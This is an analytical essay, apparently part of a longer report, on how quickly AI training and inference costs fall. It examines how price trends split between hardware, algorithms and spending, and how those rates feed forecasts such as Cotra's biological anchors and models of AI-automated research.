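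Karpathy's later work used the same hardware as his 2024 run, eight H100s, so the comparison between them doesn't involve a change of chip. In a January 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), he reported beating GPT-2 with a 3.04-hour training run that cost about $73. The cost had fallen another 9.2-fold since 2024, with a factor of 7.9 from the shorter run and 1.2 from cheaper rent for the same kind of chip. A hardware index based on rental prices would show the cheaper rent as better hardware. The target also changed, from matching GPT-2 on a single multiple-choice test in 2024 to matching it on an average of 22 evaluations in 2026.

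Karpathy calculates that the cost fell by a factor of 600 in seven years, or about 2.5× a year. That rate is close to some estimates of algorithmic progress, but it includes everything that made the job cheaper.

### From the price of answers to algorithmic progress

For a model's users, what matters is the price of running it. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how quickly that price fell between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the cheapest price any provider charged at the time, and fitted the equation

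log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

Here price is the cost of running the whole benchmark, t is the date in years, and logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)). The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in log price at a fixed score, so the price falls by a factor of exp(−β₂) a year. The main results cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

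For these models, prices fell 5.3× a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7× a year on a mock version of AIME, a mathematics competition. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, was 4.7× a year, but it is based on 13 data points and has a 90% interval of 0.7× to 32×.

Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models to remove the effect of profit margins. Anyone can download and run these models, so if one company charges much more than its costs, another can offer the same model for less. The researchers then divided the trend for open-weight models by the improvement in hardware and treated the result as algorithmic progress.

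| Annual factor | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Price fall, all models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Price fall, open-weight models | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Algorithms (open-weight fall ÷ hardware) | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Competition (fall for all models ÷ open-weight fall) | 1.2 | 2.5 |

The hardware factor may be slightly too high. It comes from reading the 30% in an Epoch AI study as an annual fall in cost (1/0.7, or 1.43). But according to the study's title, performance per dollar *improves* by around 30% a year, which is a factor of 1.30. Using 1.30 raises the algorithmic estimate to about 3.5×. Using the 49% annual growth in Epoch AI's sales-weighted chip series lowers it to about 3.1×, so the choice of hardware index matters little.

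The choice of models matters far more. With all open-weight models included, the same calculation gives only 1.9× a year on AIME and 0.85× on GPQA Diamond. The second figure would mean that models needed slightly more computation for the same score. *The Price of Progress* defends its selection by arguing that a buyer would choose the best value, and that other models may have been built for speed or for different tasks. This is reasonable for measuring the best available deal, but dropping models that offered no improvement also makes the calculation more likely to show rapid progress.

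The competition factor is harder to accept. A model costs the same per token whether it answers science or mathematics questions, so competition should have lowered prices by similar amounts for both. The gap between 1.2 and 2.5 may instead reflect faster technical progress in mathematics at companies with closed models, or noise, since the intervals are wide.

The factor for algorithms is also a remainder, so it includes better data, distillation, fuller use of each chip and any savings from shorter number formats. As support, *The Price of Progress* cites a study of energy efficiency that found a 3.1× gain after controlling for hardware. But that gain covers 2023 to 2025, so it is only about 1.8× a year.

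Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) also reports a 3× annual fall, but in the cost of *training* a model of a given capability. Training and inference costs can move in opposite directions, so the match with the inference figure is not confirmation. For example, a developer can train a small model on far more text than usual, which makes training less efficient but each later answer cheaper.

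### Why the price series disagree

Published estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper range from 7% a year to 900-fold.

| Series | What stays fixed | Price of | Period | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, token prices | Score on one benchmark | A token | April 2023 to March 2025 | 9–900× |
| Epoch AI, task prices | Score on one benchmark | A task | Since 2023 | 13× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Score on one benchmark | A benchmark run | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5–12× |
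| Zhu, quality-adjusted | Capability across many benchmarks | A token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7× |
| Zhu, same models | The model itself | A token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07× |

In Epoch AI's data, token prices fell at very different rates for different performance milestones. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. The steepest falls were the most recent, and Epoch AI warned that they might not last.

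The price per token can be misleading because models use different numbers of tokens to answer the same question. Suppose a new model costs a tenth as much per token as an old one but uses five times as many tokens because it reasons at length. The price per token has fallen tenfold, but the price of an answer has only halved. *The Price of Progress* gives this as one reason its estimates are lower than Epoch AI's, along with its later starting date and larger sample.

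Epoch AI's newer study, *The Plunging Price of Thought* by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, does count tokens. It tracks the cheapest model able to reach each score on five benchmarks. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, the cost fell 47% a quarter on average, which compounds to 13× a year. It fell 66% a quarter (75× a year) when a score had just become possible and 32% a quarter (4.7× a year) two years later. Much of the disagreement between price series could therefore come from differences in the age of the capabilities they follow.

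Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports one possible explanation from the study, that the first company to offer a capability can charge extra until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall in price came from a shrinking profit margin, and the cost of producing an answer has fallen more slowly than its price. Emberson and Roodman did not test this explanation.

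The slowest estimates come from Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, who built the kind of index that statistical agencies use for computers. He combined 4,605 benchmark scores into a single capability scale and fitted

log(price) = α + β × capability + month effect

The month effects measure how the price of a fixed capability changes. They fell by 0.51 a year in natural logarithms, which means the price fell by 40% a year, or a factor of 1.7 (95% interval 1.1 to 2.4). When Zhu instead followed the same models from month to month, prices fell only 7% a year. Companies rarely cut the price of an existing model. They release a better one at a similar price, and an index that follows individual models does not capture that improvement.

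Zhu's index covers all the models on sale and gives each listing about the same weight, while Epoch AI follows only the cheapest. That difference alone does not explain the gap between 1.7× and 13×, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest models above two fixed levels of capability and found falls of only 1.6× and 2.3× a year. The faster fall was at the higher level, which is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that newer capabilities get cheaper faster. Epoch AI also includes 2023 and 2024, lets the buyer choose how long a model reasons, and follows scores on individual tests, which developers may train for specifically.

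An index of the price per completed task would make a better comparison. Zhu published one in August 2026 but withdrew its result in a November revision. Of his three versions of the index, some now show prices rising and others show them falling, and the interval for each includes no change. The token counts come from a single measurement in summer 2026, which he had to apply to every earlier month. They also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest prices, so the index can't be used to confirm or refute the 13× figure.

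### Gains that belong to two trends

Training in FP8 needs both chips with 8-bit circuits and methods that keep the model accurate with 8-bit numbers. Suppose the two together double the speed of a job. Removing either one loses the whole gain, so an analyst who removes them one at a time will credit each with a factor of 2, for a product of 4. Crediting each with a factor of about 1.41, the square root of 2, makes the product correct, but splitting the gain equally is only a convention.

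The published series divide such gains in different ways:

| Gain | Counted by | Missed by |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 and FP4 | Huang's law, price series | FP16 speed trends, algorithmic estimates based on operations |
| Structured sparsity | Huang's law, price series if providers use it | Dense speed trends, algorithmic estimates based on parameters and tokens |
| FlashAttention | Run times, price series | Peak-speed trends, algorithmic estimates based on operations |

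A switch to a shorter number format can be counted twice when an analyst takes the hardware rate from one series and the algorithmic rate from another. Suppose a job becomes eight times cheaper because FP16 speed per dollar doubles, switching to FP8 doubles speed again, and a new method halves the operations. An analyst with an FP16 hardware index attributes 2× to hardware and 4× to algorithms, while one whose index uses the fastest format attributes 4× to hardware and 2× to algorithms. Each account is consistent, but multiplying the larger factor from each gives 16× instead of 8×.

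*The Price of Progress* divides by a hardware trend that excludes gains from shorter number formats, so its 3× includes any savings from running models in 8 bits. Multiplying that 3× by a version of Huang's law counts those savings twice. Epoch AI's series in bit-operations per dollar mostly avoids this problem for FP8 but still counts part of the gain from FP4.

Estimates of training compute can also confuse hardware gains with algorithmic progress. If an analyst estimates a model's compute from its chips and training time, and assumes FP16 for a run that used FP8, the estimate may be half the true number of operations. The model then appears to have needed less compute to reach its score than it did, and the hardware gain from 8-bit circuits is counted as algorithmic progress.

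A real training run may gain much less from FP8 than the doubled peak speed suggests. On a leaderboard that Mintlify hosts for Karpathy's project, the record that introduced FP8 cut the time to beat GPT-2 by 4%, from 3.04 hours to 2.91. The same entry also changed the size of the model, so the gain can't be attributed to FP8 alone.

The saving from sparsity can be mistakenly counted twice, once in the number of operations and again in the chip's speed. Suppose a job has 10^18 operations and the developer prunes the model so that the chip can skip half of them. The job takes 500 seconds, whether calculated as the remaining 5 × 10^17 operations at the dense speed of 10^15 FLOP/s or as the full 10^18 at the sparse rating of 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Dividing the reduced count by the sparse rating gives 250 seconds, which the chip cannot achieve. If the developer does not prune the model, using the sparse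 rating overstates the hardware gain and understates the remainder attributed to algorithms.

FlashAttention speeds up attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with others in the text. A simple program writes a table of these comparisons to the GPU's main memory and then reads it back. For 10,000 tokens, one table has 100 million entries. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks small enough to fit in the memory on the chip, so it moves far less data while doing about as many operations.

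The gain from FlashAttention therefore appears as higher utilisation. Although FlashAttention is an algorithm, estimates of algorithmic progress based on operations miss this gain, as do hardware trends based on peak speed. The NanoGPT speedrun measures time and could have captured it, but the starting program already used FlashAttention. Estimates based on prices include the gain in the remainder they attribute to algorithmic progress, so a forecaster who multiplies that rate of progress by a separate rise in utilisation counts the gain twice. Gundlach adds that such methods may help mainly by making larger models practical, a benefit that cost comparisons at a fixed model size leave out.

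Gains from better memory can be mistaken for algorithmic progress. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents has recently grown much faster than its peak computing power. An analyst who divides a fall in the price of agents' work by a hardware index based only on FLOP/s will attribute the benefit of larger and faster memory to algorithms.

### Checking a claim that one trend beats another

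Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, citing the Epoch AI study, reports that AI has become cheaper faster than computing did under Moore's law. The study compares a price fall of 13× a year for AI with 1.51× for computing, so the price of AI fell about six times as fast on a logarithmic scale. The first thing to check in any such claim is what each rate measures. Here, neither rate counts transistors, since the computing figure tracks the price of calculations and the AI figure tracks the price of reaching a given test score.

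Cheaper chips make AI cheaper, so the 13× fall in cost already includes the recent equivalent of Moore's law, the trend it is said to outpace. Dividing it by the 1.49× annual improvement in Epoch AI's chip series leaves about 8.7× for algorithms, utilisation and profit margins combined.

The periods should match as well. The computing series runs from 1940 to 2001, and the AI data start in 2023. Tom's Hardware also describes a fall by a factor of hundreds of thousands in five years, but the part before 2023 is an extrapolation.

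Trying another reasonable series also helps show whether the result holds. In Epoch AI's data, prices of two-year-old capabilities still fell 4.7× a year, much faster than the 1.51× for computing. But by Zhu's index, AI prices fell only 1.7× a year, and the interval of 1.1× to 2.4× includes the rates for both historical computing and recent AI chips. The claim therefore holds for the cheapest way to reach a given test score, but Zhu's data do not establish it for the AI market as a whole.

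## Combining the trends in a forecast

Forecasters project AI progress by multiplying growth rates for spending, hardware and algorithms. Epoch AI's dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, shows that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020 and that training costs are rising 3.5× a year. The compute that each dollar buys is therefore growing about 1.4× a year (5 ÷ 3.5). On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 78% of the growth in training compute and compute per dollar for 22%.

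Spending is also the main factor in other accounts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes the growth in training compute since 2010 mainly to larger supercomputers, which now have more than 100,000 AI chips and cost billions of dollars. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes most of the growth to increased spending.

The 1.4× comes from dividing the growth in training compute by the growth in cost, so an error in either rate changes it. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6× a year for the growth in training compute. With the same growth in cost, compute per dollar could have grown by 1.1× to 1.7× a year. The 1.4× is more believable because it is close to the 41% annual growth in FP16 speed per dollar that Del Sozzo and colleagues found.

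Using cost growth from another study can change the remainder a lot. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4× a year since 2016. Dividing 5 by 2.4 would give 2.1× a year for compute per dollar, but the two rates describe different models over different periods. Chips are also only part of the cost. Cottier and colleagues found that staff and chips each cost tens of millions of dollars for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini.

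### Each driver's share

The next table adds three rates of algorithmic progress. The lowest is Gundlach's estimate from the NanoGPT speedrun, the middle one is the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, and the highest is Ho's judgement from February 2026.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Effective compute per year | Spending | Compute per dollar | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 8× | 60% | 17% | 23% |
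| 3× | 15× | 46% | 13% | 41% |
| 10× | 50× | 32% | 9% | 59% |

Compute per dollar has the smallest share in every row, and Moore's law is only one cause of its growth. Whether spending or algorithms has the largest share depends on which rate of algorithmic progress is right.

These rates come from different periods and methods. The compute trend covers leading language models since 2020, while the 3× comes from text prediction between 2012 and 2023, and the 1.6× comes from models about the size of GPT-2. Ho's 10× also includes post-training, which the 3× leaves out. The shares are therefore too rough to show small differences between drivers.

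Growth in measured capability provides a partial check. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has risen 14 points a year at the frontier since September 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a slope of about 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute. At that slope, a 14-point rise corresponds to 8.6 times as much effective compute each year. Dividing by the 5× annual growth in training compute leaves only 1.7× a year for algorithms.

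That result favours the lowest rate in the table, but the slope is uncertain. It comes from a regression across models, and probably includes some gains that came from better methods rather than compute. If the true slope were 4 points, the same calculation would give 6.6× a year for algorithmic progress.

### Training runs and chip sales

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly than the largest training runs. According to Epoch AI, it has risen about 2.5× a year since 2024, after growing roughly 6× in 2023. Chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49× a year, so spending on chips must have grown about 1.7× a year. Hardware therefore accounts for about 44% of the growth in computing power sold, twice its share of the growth in frontier training compute.

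Training runs cannot grow faster than the supply of chips forever. Suppose the largest run uses 1% as much computing power as that year's new chips can supply. If training compute grows 5× a year and the computing power of chips sold grows 2.5×, that percentage doubles every year and reaches 100% in less than seven years. Older chips also supply computing power, which delays the limit somewhat. Epoch AI estimated that total installed capacity had grown 3.3× a year since 2022, but it can't grow faster than sales forever.

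A developer can also shift compute to training from other uses. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs. Moving the rest to those runs would give a one-time tenfold increase in training compute, equal to about 17 months of growth at 5× a year. It would also end the experiments researchers use to find better algorithms.

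The leading companies are still increasing their budgets. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× a year at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

### Five years with less spending growth

The next table shows total growth over five years if spending growth continues, halves or stops. It assumes that compute per dollar keeps growing at 1.43× a year (5 divided by 3.5). If spending growth halves, spending takes twice as long to double, so it grows 1.87× a year instead of 3.5×.

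| Spending growth | Training compute | Effective compute, algorithms at 1.6× | Algorithms at 3× | Algorithms at 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held at 3.5× | 3,125× | 33,000× | 760,000× | 310 million× |
| Halved to 1.87× | 136× | 1,400× | 33,000× | 14 million× |
| Stopped | 6× | 62× | 1,400× | 595,000× |

Over five years, spending alone contributes a factor of 525 and compute per dollar a factor of 6. Algorithms contribute a factor of 10 at the lowest rate, 243 at the middle rate and 100,000 at the highest. The top row requires budgets to grow from $1 billion for a training run today to $525 billion for its successor.

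If algorithmic progress is 3× a year and spending stops growing, developers would make as much progress in five years as they now make in 2.7. If spending growth halves instead, they would make 3.8 years' worth. If algorithmic progress is 10× a year, they would still make 3.4 years' worth in five years without any growth in spending.

The bottom row compares one year's training run with another, but a developer could also save up several years of computation for a single run. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, derives how much compute a constant annual budget accumulates:

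C(t) = C₀ × (1 + (2^(βt) − 1) / (β ln 2))

C₀ is the compute that one year's budget buys at the start, and β is the number of efficiency doublings per year. If efficiency improves 1.43× a year, β is 0.51 and C(5) is about 15 times C₀. If hardware stopped improving as well, C(5) would be six times C₀. A developer who followed this plan would wait five years for the finished model, so few companies would try it.

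Large differences in compute lead to smaller differences in performance. Lu uses a scaling law in which the excess loss, meaning the loss above its lowest possible value, is proportional to compute to the power −0.063. With algorithmic progress at 3×, the scenario in the top row of the table would cut the excess loss by 57%, and the one in the bottom row would cut it by 37%. The first scenario uses 525 times as much effective compute as the second, but its reduction in excess loss is only about one and a half times as large. These figures apply only to text prediction, and performance on a particular task could improve much more abruptly.

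### What Kurzweil and Cotra assumed

The futurist Ray Kurzweil based his forecasts mainly on the price of computation. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he wrote that computing speed per dollar was doubling every year and that this rate was increasing. He expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second around 2023, which he considered the capacity of a human brain.

An H100 cost around $30,000 in 2023 and did 10^15 operations per second in FP16, or about 3 × 10^13 per $1,000, roughly 600 times less than Kurzweil predicted. Consumer graphics cards came several times closer. The main error was the growth rate, because FP16 speed per dollar on data-centre GPUs has doubled about every two years. Over 22 years, that gives a factor of about 2,000, compared with 4 million for yearly doublings.

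Kurzweil's comparison also assumed a fixed budget of $1,000, whereas AI companies bought chips in very large numbers. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has a peak of 10^20 operations per second, 5,000 times his figure for a brain. A forecaster who looked only at computing per dollar would have missed the growth in spending on chips, which was the largest cause of growth in training compute.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave each driver its own rate in her 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. She first estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system, one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her "anchors" were biological quantities, such as the computation a brain performs over a lifetime and the computation in all of evolution. She then looked for the year in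 which a developer could afford the training run:

training budget × compute per dollar × algorithmic gain ≥ compute required with 2020 methods

She expected spending on the largest run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then grow more slowly. The next table compares her later rates with the trends at the start of this calculation, using 3× for algorithms.

| Driver | Cotra's assumption | Growth per year | Measured trend |
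|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | Doubles every 2.5 years | 1.32× | 1.4× |
| Spending after 2025 | Doubles every 2 years | 1.41× | 3.5× |
| Algorithms | Requirement halves every 2 to 3 years | 1.26–1.41× | 3× |
| Effective compute | Product of the three | 2.4–2.6× | 15× |

Her hardware rate was nearly right, but her algorithmic rate was too low by most later estimates. Her spending forecast is harder to check, because the 3.5× trend mostly describes the years before 2025, when she also expected rapid growth. But the growth at Anthropic and OpenAI shows that the slowdown she assumed had not reached the leading companies by late 2026.

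These rates strongly affect the forecast date. A millionfold increase in effective compute would take about 15 years at 2.5× a year and about five at 15×. Cotra's 2020 forecast centred on the 2050s, and in 2022 she moved her own estimate to 2040. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) credits her report with foreseeing the AI boom but considers a date in the 2050s no longer plausible. Correcting the growth rates does not make the biological anchors right, however, because the compute that transformative AI requires is a separate and much less certain assumption.

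Newer forecasts use faster rates. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, assumes that training compute grows 4.5× a year and algorithmic efficiency about 3.6×, following a 2025 forecast by Whitfill and two colleagues. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 46% of the resulting growth in effective compute, with a range of 31% to 71%. Tadepalli applies this share to the time horizon of AI models, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

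### When multiplying the trends fails

Multiplying the rates assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same pace if training compute grew more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues compare two formulas to show what happens if that assumption is wrong. C is capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute:

C = A × T

C = min(A, T) × T

In the first formula, better algorithms help equally at every scale. In the second, they help only until A reaches T, after which a developer needs more compute to benefit from further improvement. The numbers below are invented.

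| A | T | A × T | min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 million | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 million | 1 million |

From the first row to the second, algorithms become 100 times better, which raises capability 100-fold under the first formula but not at all under the second. In the third row, the developer uses ten times as much compute. This raises capability tenfold under the first formula and 100-fold under the second, because the extra compute also puts the better algorithms to use.

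If compute stops growing, capability under the first formula keeps rising as fast as algorithms improve. Under the second, it rises until A reaches T and then stays at T². After that, someone who measured progress by dividing C by T would find none, even if researchers were still inventing better methods.

Cunningham and colleagues describe the second formula as an extreme case and claim that the work of Gundlach and colleagues conclusively shows the first to be wrong. The latter claim is too strong, because the evidence that gains grow with scale comes mostly from small experiments and a long extrapolation. But it is strong enough evidence to cast doubt on any forecast that changes the growth of compute while assuming the same rate of algorithmic progress.

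The bottom row of the five-year projection has this problem. If algorithmic progress slowed from 3× to 1.6× a year without larger budgets, effective compute would grow 62-fold in five years instead of 1,400-fold. Gundlach's figure of 1.58× a year for a fixed 10^18 FLOP suggests such a slowdown is possible. But developers in the projection would still get six times as much compute from better hardware, so their progress might not slow that much.

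Algorithmic progress also depends on compute, because researchers need it to run experiments. A developer that stops buying chips limits both its experiments and the size of its training runs. Better models also bring in revenue, which pays for more chips. A forecaster who treats spending, hardware and algorithms as independent trends leaves out both effects.

### Cheaper work and new abilities

Tadepalli argues that a single rate of algorithmic progress combines improvements in efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much useful work a unit of compute does on tasks that AI can already perform, so a model that writes the same program with half the compute is more efficient. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can perform, and it grows when a model can run an experiment that no earlier model could.

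The difference matters for forecasts in which AI does AI research. Many older models add up all research labour, so enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks, and progress on one cannot fully make up for neglect of another. If AI can do half the tasks, research output can never exceed about six times what the human researchers could produce alone, however cheap AI becomes. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which the slowest-improving part of a process comes to limit the whole.

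Growth is also limited if AI becomes more capable but not more efficient. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 1,000. Teaching the AI to do more tasks spreads the same chips across more work, so total output can at most double unless each chip does more.

A software intelligence explosion, in Tadepalli's definition, is progress that keeps accelerating with no additional chips or researchers. The model requires two ratios to exceed one:

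efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

capability returns = growth of the limit set by human-only tasks / growth of research effort

Efficiency returns above one mean that each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles efficiency, which is enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows at a logarithmic rate of 0.92 a year, or 2.5×, and research effort at 0.86, or 2.4×. Dividing the first rate by the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

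Nobody has a full list of research tasks and which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates capability from time horizons. Since 2023, the time horizon of leading models has doubled about every 131 days on tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Tadepalli estimates how research work divides between short and long tasks, and calculates from this that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that previously only humans could do. After removing the part of the trend due to growing compute, Tadepalli estimates capability returns of 3.45.

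Tadepalli then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Both ratios exceeded one in 49% of the draws. In another 37%, only capability improved fast enough. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because that figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, because efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of draws.

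The efficiency estimate also has weaknesses. Half of its weight comes from the falling price of answers from open-weight models, and half from three estimates of training efficiency. One of those three, the part of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues found at every scale, is only about 1.09× a year. These sources measure different things, so averaging them does not make the result much more certain.

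Tadepalli's 46% share for algorithms implies that time horizons would double every 285 days instead of every 131 if compute stopped growing. But that share assumes that algorithms and compute contribute separately, as in the first formula of Cunningham and colleagues. Tadepalli's model also leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it can show whether AI could supply enough research labour, but not whether the developer would have enough compute to test and use the resulting ideas.

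### If AI does the research

Cunningham and colleagues ask when better AI would speed up research enough to make progress accelerate without more compute or human labour. They multiply three quantities and require the product to exceed one:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

They calculate the return to research by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research inputs. They assume both grow 3× a year, so the return is 1. They also assume that algorithms have the same effect on capability as compute, a slope of 6.5 index points. The condition then holds if one extra index point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

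Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point on the index actually raises productivity by about 9%. The estimate is based on Anthropic engineers' reports that AI made them four times as productive, after the index had risen 16 points since early 2025 (ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But they expect the effect of each point to grow as models improve, so a result below the threshold today does not rule out acceleration later.

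Both calculations are sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress. The next table changes only that rate and keeps the other inputs.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Effect per index point needed for acceleration (estimated actual effect: 0.09) | Tadepalli's efficiency returns (must exceed 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| 3× | 0.15 | 1.28 |
| 10× | 0.07 | 2.68 |

If algorithmic progress is 1.6× a year, neither condition holds. At 10×, both do, although Tadepalli also requires capability to grow fast enough. At 3×, only one does, partly because Cunningham and colleagues include computing for experiments in research effort, while Tadepalli counts only the growth in staff. Whether AI research could speed itself up therefore depends on how algorithmic progress is measured.

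Scale dependence could change the result again. Under the second formula, better algorithms add nothing to capability once A exceeds T, so the third quantity in the condition falls to zero. AI researchers could then discover excellent methods but have to wait for more chips before those methods produced a better model.

Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. They had little reason to look for methods suited to a fixed budget. If compute stopped growing, human or automated researchers might turn to methods that get more from small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that inventors look for ways to save whatever is scarce.

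The NanoGPT speedrun gives the reply some support, since contestants found large savings for a small model on fixed hardware. It is less clear that AI can keep finding them. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the same training program. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human work diminished much more slowly, and each 1% gain in speed cost an estimated $2,500 or so.
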